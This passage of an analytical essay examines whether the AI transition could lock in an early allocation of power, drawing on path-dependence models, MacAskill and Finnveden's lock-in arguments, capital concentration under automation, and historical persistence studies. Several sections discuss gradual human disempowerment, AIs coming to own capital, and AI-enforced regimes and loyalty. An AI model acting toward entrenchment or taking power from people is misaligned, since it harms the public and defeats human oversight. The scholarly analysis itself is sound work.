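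The four years between the closing date of 2027 and the crisis in 2031 equal the two delays added together. If the closing date was calculated by subtracting those delays, it depends mainly on the date of the crisis, which varies a great deal. With slower forecasts of job losses, the simulated companies reach 60 percent around 2038 or 2041, which would move the closing date to 2034 or 2037. Changing the delay in public awareness within the author's range of one to three years moves the closing date by another two years. An agency with standing powers could cut the policy delay to under eighteen months, which would keep the window open at least a year longer. The author would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years, several times as long as the window had left in 2026.

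Some of the reasoning is also faulty. From METR's seven-month doubling time for AI tasks, the author concludes that a leading laboratory must keep pulling further ahead of the rest. That does not follow if every laboratory improves at that pace, as the example of the two developers showed. The author measures capture by the growth of lobbying budgets, such as OpenAI's sevenfold increase in a year, but a bigger budget does not show how much a law was weakened. The simulation also treats the companies as one bloc, though ten competitors that share 60 percent of economic power are in a very different position from a single company that holds that share alone.

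The author anticipates the objection that democracies have broken up concentrated power before, as the United States did with Standard Oil and AT&T. The author replies that workers and consumers could still impose costs on those companies while they organised, whereas mass unemployment would alert people to the problem and take away their leverage at the same time. This reply is the strongest part of the case, and it does not depend on the year 2027. Another objection is that open-weight models spread power, but the author answers that compute, capital and distribution remain concentrated. The author concedes that the simulation gives too little weight to rivalry between the United States and China, which might keep either country's companies from dominating.

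### Change without a window

Some political scientists doubt that lasting change needs a short decisive period. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that institutions can change profoundly through small steps. In what they call layering, reformers add new rules to old ones, and the additions slowly take over. For example, an AI institute might begin by running voluntary tests of models and end up deciding which ones companies can sell.

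Rules can also stay the same while the world changes around them, so that their effects change. Streeck and Thelen call this drift. American privacy law drifted when deepfakes appeared. In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose, as Hegseth did when he used the supply-chain-risk label against a company that had refused his contract terms.

If power over AI mostly shifts in these ways, no single year is critical, and someone who waits for a decisive moment may miss a long series of smaller chances. Reformers would also have more time than the argument for a short window implies, although a gradual change can still become irreversible.

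Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). AI replaces people first in jobs and then in economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and a state run largely by AI works efficiently without its citizens' participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, though nobody has seized power and no AI system has suddenly escaped control.

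Under gradual disempowerment, both the gap in the formula and the means of closing it change slowly. R shrinks because people who have lost their place in the economy and the administration have less to bargain with. If the gap grows at a rate of 0.05 a year and R shrinks at the same rate, the window in the earlier example lasts 23 years. That is a long time for a government, but it could count as short compared with an outcome that lasts for centuries. Gradual disempowerment therefore conflicts more with the idea of a sudden juncture than with that of a window.

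Petr Jedlička objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but real people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. The expectation of superhuman AI might even provoke upheaval before any such system exists, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a break in social life caused by anticipating a technological singularity.

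His historical analogies suggest that resistance is likely, but they don't show how strong it would be or whether it would come in time. People would also be resisting through the jobs, votes and organisations that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. If he is right about anticipation, though, the date of a technical breakthrough is a poor guide to when the window opens or closes. A wave of strikes against automation, for example, could reopen the question of who controls the data centres years after it seemed settled.

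## How far early allocations constrain later ones

An early allocation of power can determine who is strong next year and still have no effect a century later. The fourth premise, that early allocations persist strongly enough to matter, therefore depends on how slowly their effects fade and whether anything could stop that.

### Path dependence and lock-in

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes several claims that people make when they say history matters. A process is path-dependent if the next outcome depends on earlier events and their order. If only the tally of earlier events matters, Page calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". For example, a juror's vote is phat-dependent if it depends only on the count of votes so far, and path-dependent if it also depends on who spoke first.

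In early path dependence, chance events at the start affect the odds of all later outcomes but don't determine them. Courts, for example, give weight to old precedents but sometimes overturn them.

Page also distinguishes effects on particular outcomes from effects on the long-run pattern. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill influenced which parts of the American West filled up first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California even without it. Only an effect on the long-run pattern would support the fourth premise.

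It is harder for an early allocation of power to have a permanent effect than it seems, because of a result called the ergodic theorem. The theorem applies when the world can be in any of a limited number of arrangements, the chances of moving between them never change, and some route, however unlikely, leads from each arrangement to every other. The long-run odds of each arrangement are then the same wherever the world starts. For example, suppose the world has either one dominant power or a balance among several, with a 1 percent chance of switching each decade. A world that starts with a dominant power has a 68 percent chance of having one after five hundred years. After five thousand years the chance is almost exactly 50 percent, as it is for a world that started with a balance.

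Anyone who thinks early allocations matter in the very long run therefore has to say which assumption fails. Most mechanisms that writers propose for AI would make leaving an arrangement either impossible or less and less likely.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a realistic chance afterwards. Change can continue after lock-in. If the United States rather than China became the only superpower, its form of government might change many times, but the event could still count as lock-in because it had ruled out so many futures. Change also doesn't have to be impossible, so a ruler who could alter the constitution but never will has locked it in just as firmly.

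### Measuring constraint with an urn

A simple game shows how early events can gradually constrain later ones. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If red balls are one company's chips and black balls are its rival's, each company's chance of getting the next chip equals its current share of the chips.

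The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. After *n* draws, the best forecast of the final red share is the current share, *m*. The final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the current numbers of red and black balls, so its variance is

m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

The table gives the standard deviation when two-thirds of the balls are red. It also shows how much someone could shift the expected final share by choosing the colour of the next ball.

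| Draws so far | Standard deviation of the final red share | Effect of choosing the next ball, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.1 |

A company that holds two-thirds of the chips after ten draws could easily end up with half of them or four-fifths, but one that holds two-thirds after a thousand draws will almost certainly finish within a few points of that share. The opportunity to intervene doesn't end at a particular moment, but intervening has less effect the later it happens.

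Page points out that three reds followed by a black leave the same urn as a black followed by three reds, so the early draws aren't special in themselves. An early ball has more influence only because the urn holds fewer balls when it goes in.

Compute does not yet behave like this, because each year's new chips are not a shrinking part of the total. At the growth rate Li estimated, 62 percent of next year's stock will be new. If a single winner took all the new chips each year, a company with two-thirds of the stock could have 87 percent a year later, or 25 percent. Its share would keep swinging until one side had nearly all the chips. Rapid growth therefore makes early allocations constrain later ones less, although a company with two-thirds of the chips would still have a two-thirds chance of ending up with nearly all of them.

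Stronger reinforcement settles the outcome much sooner. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red, the next ball is red with probability 4/5, and if reds keep coming, the probability rises to 9/10 and then 16/17. There is a 54 percent chance that the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn. Even if it isn't, every draw after some point is the same colour. In the ordinary urn, both colours are certain to keep turning up.

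Reinforcement does not guarantee that the starting point matters, though. In one of Page's urn models, drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, but brown gains so much more than maroon that brown always takes over. If AI favoured centralised control that strongly, power would end up centralised whoever held it at first. In another model, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the urn always returns to an even split, much as rival states may join forces against the leading state.

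In *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, Crouch and Farrell (2002) criticize political scientists for treating path dependence as deterministic, although alternative paths remain possible in the original urn model. People may be able to take one of these paths when they see a need to change. An early allocation binds permanently only if something removes the alternatives or keeps people from using them.

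### Constitutions that AI enforces

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) gives two reasons why power has kept shifting until now. First, people could not control the distant future, because they died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Second, inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign enemies upset their plans. MacAskill expects advanced AI to weaken both obstacles to lasting control.

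His main example is a dominant power that wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal AIs. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, and as later systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution as it was originally meant.

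Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They consider two steps of their argument well supported: that information can be preserved, and that a dominant institution can defend itself against rivals. Information can be preserved by storing several copies and correcting errors by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent.

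Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the AI would stay loyal. Majority voting removes random errors, but not mistakes that every copy makes because of a shared flaw in training. An institution could limit the danger by resetting its systems often or by forbidding lines of thought that might change their values, even if this meant an end to philosophy. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic say that the companies' best unreleased models are already hard to control, so loyalty over millions of years is a large assumption.

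Two countries could use the same method for a treaty. Each would need proof that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of what neural networks have learned. Verification is the weakest part of the method because a hidden unit of disloyal systems might be enough to overturn the treaty. Neither side could safely rely on an inspection that covered only most of the other's systems.

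### Undying rulers and designed successors

Death has always limited how long one person can rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime might never end. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but weaker effect.

The evidence on how much leaders' deaths have mattered is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. If that is right, dictators mostly lose power for reasons other than ageing, and living longer would do little to extend the rule of a dictator who could not also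 prevent coups.

Even a ruler who lived for a thousand years might change their opinions. MacAskill thinks people may learn to edit their own beliefs, so that a zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence. That would keep the ruler's aims from changing, but only if the ruler wanted it and the technology worked as intended.

A ruler could also die and leave power to successors designed to share the same values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, and their makers would choose what the AIs want. A dictatorship could then do without mass surveillance, because its subjects would approve of the regime. Even a democracy might entrench the morality of its time by training each new generation to agree with the last.

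This mechanism depends on a few actors keeping precise control over what the new minds value. If thousands of organisations designed minds with different aims, each might preserve its own values while their relative power kept shifting. The early allocation of power would then matter less than which designers made the most successful minds.

### Hegemony and claims in space

An outside enemy can end even a very stable regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after twelve years. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was largely isolated, but returned to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues use cases like these to explain why a world government, or one country that dominated all others, could be more stable than any past state. It would have no foreign enemies, and it could build enough loyal AI to watch anyone who might become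 a threat.

New technology could still unsettle an early allocation of power. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. MacAskill expects technology to stop causing such changes once society has discovered nearly everything it can. Finnveden and colleagues think a sufficiently dominant group would be safe from such upheaval even before then, because no invention would give a weak rival enough of an advantage to threaten it.

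The argument is weakest for the period before dominance is secure. MacAskill relies on an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one, but laboratories' leads have so far been short. The generals and executives who control a hegemon's AI systems could also turn on one another. A dictator might even choose to give up power, though MacAskill considers that less likely than an attempt to entrench it.

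An allocation could also become fixed without a hegemon if defence became permanently easier than attack. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems would probably keep their advantage, although he isn't confident. An attacker would have to cross light years of space in full view. The defender could keep moving its assets, surround itself with dust that would destroy fast ships, or threaten to ruin everything worth taking.

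Whoever claimed the stars first could keep them. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. The groups that were strongest at the time would gain most if settlers could keep whatever they reached, while the richest would gain most if governments auctioned star systems.

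MacAskill does not regard frozen borders alone as lock-in, because ideas could still spread between territories and change how people use them. A colony too distant for any rival to conquer is equally safe from the government that founded it, so that government keeps control only if the colonists, or the AIs that run the colony, remain loyal. The AI-enforced constitution depends on loyalty in the same way.

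Claims to resources within the solar system could matter much sooner than claims to more distant ones. MacAskill notes that the solar system's resources could increase a country's energy supply a billionfold, enough to outgrow its rivals without fighting them. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back. Within the solar system, rivals are close enough to attack the launch sites, so the advantages of distance do not yet apply.

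### Who owns the capital

Ordinary property ownership could make an early allocation last. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that once AI and robots can replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute it.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra people to swing them, so when the rich accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and workers' wages rose. This correction disappears if robots can swing the hammers, because capital can then multiply without workers, and its owners receive nearly all income.

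The starting point would be very unequal. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42 before redistribution, American wealth scores 0.75, and shareholdings in public companies score over 0.9. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour. Their relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they already had.

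Trammell and Patel state their key assumptions fairly explicitly, although Zvi Mowshowitz, in the debate over their essay, complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often don't. Inequality would stabilise at a very high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. It keeps growing if the rich save more or earn higher returns, and Trammell and Patel expect both. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent.

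However, Trammell and Patel's own reasoning implies that patience and investment returns can outweigh a large head start over long periods. An owner with 1 percent of the world's capital, whose fortune grew by 22 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 20 percent, would own half of the world's capital after about 280 years. The early rich therefore stay ahead only if they keep saving and investing at least as well as others. Trammell and Patel expect some of them to commit their heirs to doing so through trusts, perhaps with AI trustees.

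In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the premise that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He finds a rising capital share plausible, but argues that it could reach 100 percent only if people had no comparative advantage in anything or if capital kept growing without limit. For capital to keep growing, new machines must always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to exceed 33 percent however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, capital stops growing and workers keep some share of income, perhaps 20 or 30 percent.

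Albrecht's objection weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it. Workers with a quarter of all income could save and buy into the capital stock, which would slowly dilute the early fortunes. But the owners of capital would still receive three-quarters of income, so their starting positions would matter far more than they do today. Rapid depreciation also hurts early owners directly, since equipment that loses 30 percent of its value each year keeps only 17 percent after five years.

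Demand for human work might also slow the process, since people may prefer a human barista or ballerina. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the interviewer doubts that this effect would last, because people spend part of their wages on automated goods and machines don't pay for human contact in return. Money may therefore steadily leave the human economy.

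A more basic objection is that today's owners may not keep their capital. Commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AIs would probably end up owning it, because fast change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know better than people which ones to hold. In that case the early division of wealth among people would hardly matter, because their combined share would approach zero.

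Governments could also override the early allocation. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, worldwide tax on capital, and expect redistribution to become easier in a democracy because there would be less need to reward hard work. But capital would also become easier to move. At a return of 100 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country would have twice as much there as elsewhere within a year. Albrecht adds that even a global tax can discourage people from building capital, which lowers wages for as long as labour still matters. Fortunes survive only while states protect them, so whether property gives its owners lasting power depends on who controls the states.

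### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these technologies has to exist when a group first takes power. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in office for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 in power very likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added to life expectancy faster than they aged. The point of no return could therefore come years before anyone can build a permanent regime.

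Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why lock-in might be easy to start. Rulers could build up stability gradually, adding better technology as it appeared. They could also begin before knowing what they wanted to preserve. A cautious government might make society stable for a few decades to survive a dangerous period, and only later decide which values to lock in.

How long the regime lasts depends on how fast its risk of failure falls. If each term has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 35 percent. The table compares this with two cases in which the risk also starts at 10 percent but declines. If each term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms last about 10,000 years and twenty last more than 10 million.

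| Risk of failure in each term | Chance of surviving 10 terms | 20 terms | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 percent | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| 10 percent divided by the number of the term (10, 5, 3.3, ...) | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Halves each term (10, 5, 2.5, ...) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk falls continually and the regime is still certain to fail eventually. For permanence, the risks have to shrink so fast that their total over all future time is finite. MacAskill states the condition in terms of the hazard rate *h(t)*, the risk of failure per unit of time at time *t*. The chance of surviving until time *T* is

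S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

This stays above zero forever only if the integral stays finite, which requires *h(t)* to fall faster than 1/t. If each term carries a 10 percent risk and lasts twice as long as the one before, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slightly too slow.

For most purposes, it makes little difference whether a regime is permanent or just lasts extremely long. A 12 percent chance of lasting 10 million years would be more than enough for the fourth premise. The assumption that the terms can keep doubling while the risk stays the same is more doubtful. If the regime could secure only ten years at a time, with the same 90 percent chance each time, it would have almost no chance of reaching 1,000 years. Longer terms leave more time for coups, inventions and disputed successions, so the rulers' methods of control would have to improve faster than these dangers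 accumulate. The early terms are the hardest, because the rulers would still depend on people who could refuse to obey.

MacAskill suggests that America's founders might already have achieved something similar. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and AI institutions might one day enforce them if the United States wins the race to superintelligence. This is a weak example of escape velocity. The constitution may have improved the odds of a liberal future, but the outcome would still depend on who wins that race and what the winner does.

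### Whether the effects wash out

The general objection is that effects wash out, meaning that after some point an action makes no predictable difference to how good the future is. Empires, religions and fortunes have come and gone, and if a civilisation lasts for millions of years, the effects of who owned its first data centres will have time to disappear. The example of the two arrangements supports this objection, since even a 1 percent chance of change per decade erased the influence of the starting point within five thousand years.

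MacAskill replies that past flux does not imply future flux. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, the probability would be 63 percent within 1,000 years and 99 percent within 5,000.

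A 0.1 percent annual chance of lock-in is a good reason to expect it eventually, but a much weaker reason to think the AI transition will decide what gets locked in. At that rate the average wait is 1,000 years, long enough for later events to undo the allocations of the 2020s first. The fourth premise holds only if a stable state arrives soon after the transition, or if a chain of short-term entrenchments lasts until one does. MacAskill expects AI to produce the relevant technologies within years or decades, so his reply depends heavily on his forecast of explosive progress.

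MacAskill also argues that many people who make the wash-out objection are inconsistent. They often treat human extinction as the one event with permanent effects. But he thinks it more likely than not that another species would evolve to rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If either happened, extinction would mostly change who lives here. Similarly, someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future must believe that one civilisation would be better than another, and that today's actions can affect which one exists. This reply works against people who hold these views, but not against someone who doubts every prediction about the distant future.

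MacAskill's own estimate is moderate and based on personal judgement rather than calculation. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

The urn illustrates the size of such a change. Before anyone draws a ball, the final red share has a variance of 1/12. The first draw reduces the variance by a third, to 1/18. If that ball is red, the chance that red ends up with the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. The first draw therefore matters a great deal, but black still ends up with the majority a quarter of the time, and the standard deviation falls by only 18 percent.

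MacAskill's figure also covers more than the allocation of power. It concerns how good the future will be, so it includes changes in values that might occur no matter who controlled the chips and model weights. On his estimate, the early allocation of power accounts for only part of a third of the variance, and the other two-thirds would remain unresolved at the end of the century.

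## What history shows about junctures and persistence

Nobody has lived through an AI transition, so evidence on whether early allocations of power last has to come from other parts of history. Historians and economists have studied plagues, forced labour, bombed cities and divided countries. Some of these cases suggest that small differences can grow into large ones, and some that an effect can outlive its cause by centuries. Others suggest that even enormous shocks can have little lasting effect.

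### Similar beginnings, different states

Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known example of a small difference that grew is the Black Death. Lords in both eastern and western Europe tried to cap workers' pay after the plague, but only the eastern lords could enforce the caps. England's Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their level before the plague, but employers who needed workers paid more anyway. Nagar and Eaves, who retell the example, write that western lords did not cap pay, which overlooks this attempt. The difference in enforcement fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which western peasants were already slightly better placed to resist.

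The dates fit the story less well. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson report that peasants in Mecklenburg, in north-eastern Germany, owed a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600. So serfdom tightened there about two centuries after the plague arrived. By then western cities were buying large amounts of Baltic grain, which gave eastern lords a new reason to force peasants to work.

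The Black Death may also have hit some regions harder than others. In a 2022 study, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace how much land Europeans farmed before and after the plague. Farming shrank sharply in parts of France, Scandinavia and Italy, but continued or even expanded in much of central and eastern Europe. If fewer people died in the east, east and west were reacting to shocks of different sizes.

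The historian Robert Brenner, whose 1976 article started a long debate on the subject, agrees that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome. But he traces that balance to centuries of village organisation in the west and to settlement led by lords in the east. On his account, the initial difference was old and large, and the plague only revealed it.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate their model of competition between state and society with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. In 1291, men from three Alpine valleys swore to help one another and to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. They and their allies defeated Habsburg armies in 1315 and 1386, and from 1415 delegates from all the cantons met regularly. The Swiss state grew out of these assemblies and remained answerable to them.

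Brandenburg-Prussia also had representative assemblies, called Estates. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, persuaded the Estates of Brandenburg to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and to let his own officials collect the money. In return, the nobles paid no tax. He then used his new bureaucracy to tax without consent, and had leading opponents intimidated or arrested. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. In Montenegro, by contrast, clans successfully resisted every attempt to build a state. They revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

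War pushed Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro towards stronger government, with different results. The Habsburg threat led the independent-minded Swiss cantons to unite, while the Thirty Years' War helped Prussia's rulers overpower the Estates. Constant fighting with the Ottomans made Montenegro's clans cooperate more, but not enough to accept a state. The model predicts this pattern when the same shock hits countries in different basins of attraction.

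Two parts of the comparison are weaker than they look. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the differences between the three around 1600 as relatively small. But by then the Swiss had been building common institutions for three hundred years and had been largely independent since 1499, so they were already well inside their own basin. The claim that the Swiss state ended up stronger than the Prussian one also depends on a rough estimate. Prussia's taxes came to about 5 percent of national income in 1860, while Swiss federal taxes came to only 1.8 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson raise the Swiss figure to about 10 percent to include cantonal taxes. They found no cantonal figures from the time, so they infer them largely from data that begin in 1965.

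Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to replace such narratives with numbers, at a total cost of about $15. Four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, scored the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, on scales from 0 to 10. For each decade, a model was given its scores for earlier decades, listed the main events and trends, and then chose its new scores.

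The resulting paths mostly match Acemoglu and Robinson's book on the narrow corridor. Britain stays inside the corridor throughout, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 move into state dominance. Zambia is the clear exception. Songhori expected a weak state that existed mainly on paper, but the models placed it in the corridor because of its peaceful transfers of power since 1991. Chile is the most interesting case for the AI argument because it shows that losing a balance of power need not be permanent. It left the corridor with the 1973 coup and headed back after 1990.

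The match with the book is weak evidence for the theory, because the models can draw on the book when they score. The scoring prompt names it, and a sample answer about Britain in the 1830s mentions that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example of the corridor. Each score also depends on the ones before it, which builds in some path dependence, so a smooth path could come from the prompt as easily as from the country's history.

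Songhori compared the scores with those of V-Dem, a large project that has experts rate countries' political institutions. For changes from one decade to the next, the correlation on society's power is 0.66 for China but only 0.21 for Britain. On state power it is close to zero for most countries, partly because V-Dem's measure of the state covers only control of territory. V-Dem's ratings are probably in the models' training data, so Songhori treats even good agreement as consistency with expert opinion, not as proof of accuracy. The paper also mistakenly puts Mobutu's regime before Congo's collapse around independence in 1960, although he took full power in 1965.

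Songhori drew the corridor's edges by hand as an illustration, so the study cannot show where a boundary between basins lies, or whether two countries that started close together on opposite sides of it moved apart.

### Effects that outlived their causes

Economists have better evidence on persistence, because they can sometimes compare places that differed little except in their history. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) studies a forced labour system that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, while communities just outside the mita's boundary were exempt.

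Dell used a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the land has the same altitude on both sides. Just before the mita began, Spanish officials had assessed what each community could afford to pay in tribute, and their assessments were also about the same on both sides. Any large gap today is therefore likely to come from the mita or its consequences. Dell estimated household consumption in 2001 and the share of children aged six to nine in 2005 whose growth was stunted, with three different ways of allowing for location. For districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary, her estimates give these differences:

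| Allowance for location | Consumption in mita districts | 95 percent range | Extra stunted children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 28% lower | 53% lower to 10% higher | 8.7 percentage points |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower | 40% to 13% lower | 7.8 points |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower | 33% to 4% lower | 6.4 points |

The estimate from the most flexible method, in the first row, is consistent with equal consumption on both sides. The evidence on stunting is firmer because it covers about 100,000 children, while the consumption data cover about 1,000 households.

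Dell traces the gap mainly to land ownership. Spanish officials kept large estates out of the mita districts so that landowners would not compete with the mines for workers. Outside those districts, landowners had secure titles and enough political influence to get roads built, and small farmers still use those roads. After the mita ended, Peru abolished communal land ownership in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed.

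Migration may also explain part of the gap. *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru's mining* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2016) found that mita districts have 47 percent fewer surnames today, a sign that people moved away or avoided moving in. Dell's evidence from 1689 also suggests this. If healthier or better educated people were more likely to leave, their departure may be part of why the districts are poorer.

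Spanish rule in Peru ended in the 1820s, so the effects have outlasted both the mita and the empire that imposed it. This supports the AI argument's premise that an allocation of power can matter after it has ended. But each step Dell traces was a later decision that someone could have made differently. If the new republic had given peasants secure land titles, the gap might have closed.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found that towns persisted after the original reason for them had disappeared. Early American traders had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the cargo overland, a practice called portage. Towns grew up at these stops, including Richmond, Virginia. Railways and canals then made the stops unnecessary. In river counties at the rapids, an average of 13 percent of jobs were in water transport in 1880, and less than 3 percent were by 1930.

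Yet the towns did not shrink. Bleakley and Lin compared places within 15 miles of a former portage with others in the same river basins. In 2000, places near a portage were about 2.5 to 3 times as densely populated as similar places, depending on the size of the areas compared. Portage sites with more land upstream, and so more potential trade, are denser still. Louisville, Georgia, had little land upstream. It was briefly the state capital around 1800 but is now about a tenth the size of nearby Augusta.

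Old buildings cannot explain why the towns lasted, because little of today's housing dates from the portage era. Bleakley and Lin think it more likely that people and firms want to be near each other, and so gather where a town already exists. They cannot rule out that some large old investment they did not measure keeps the towns going. Still, the attraction of an existing town looks very much like the increasing returns that Arthur described for technologies.

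A shock can also move an activity permanently. In *History and Industry Location* (2007, final version 2011), Redding, Sturm and Wolf studied the location of Germany's main airport before and after the country's division. In 1937, Berlin handled 31 percent of German air passengers and Frankfurt handled 10 percent. In 1988, with West Berlin surrounded by East Germany, Berlin handled 8 percent of West German passengers and Frankfurt handled 37 percent. After reunification in 1990, Frankfurt's share rose slightly and Berlin's slowly declined.

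Frankfurt remains Germany's main air hub because the hub is already there, not because of the city's location. Redding and colleagues found that its dominance comes entirely from passengers changing planes, and that other German cities would be about as profitable as hubs. The difference in profit is small compared with the cost of building a new hub. Germany's parliament voted in 1991 to move itself and most ministries back to Berlin after four decades away, but nobody had enough reason to pay to move the hub back.

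### Bombed cities and doubtful data

Davis and Weinstein tested how much history matters by studying whether the Allied bombing of Japan changed the future of its cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) found that the bombed cities returned to their earlier paths of population growth within about twenty years. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, which covered eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities, found that a city typically recovered its share of manufacturing too. The second paper concluded that the data gave no support to the idea that cities have more than one stable outcome.

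These results count against the view that any large shock can redirect history. They are less clear evidence against lasting effects in general, because the prewar pattern of cities persisted. Redding and colleagues point out that roads, property rights and some buildings survived the bombing, so people had good reasons to rebuild in the same places. The war was also short compared with Germany's division. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that even Hiroshima regained its internal layout within five years of the atomic bomb. But their model of the city has another stable outcome, so a quick recovery does not prove that recovery was the only possibility.

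Germany's experience suggests that politics can affect whether a city recovers from war. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that West German cities regained their populations much as Japan's did, but East German cities did not follow the same pattern. East German cities had suffered similar destruction but had a different government and economic system after the war.

Other critics dispute the evidence for persistence itself. In a 2001 article, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson argued that Europeans set up exploitative institutions in colonies where disease killed settlers, and that these institutions still make those countries poor. They used early death rates to separate the effect of institutions from other causes. In 2012 David Albouy objected that 36 of their 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on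 campaign with soldiers in barracks. With his corrections, the link between death rates and institutions became too weak to support the conclusion. The three replied that he had discarded almost 60 percent of the sample without good reason, and that limiting the influence of extreme death rates made their result stronger.

A more general problem is that neighbouring places resemble one another. If a researcher compares 100 districts and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, their average contains only as much information as about nine independent districts. A result that seems to be six standard errors from zero is then less than two away, and chance could plausibly produce it.

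Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, ran regressions on artificial data in which both variables were random patterns spread over a map, and many of the results looked highly significant. Kelly (2021) then examined twenty published studies of persistence and found that few predicted modern outcomes much better than such random patterns did. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, added further tests of the same kind.

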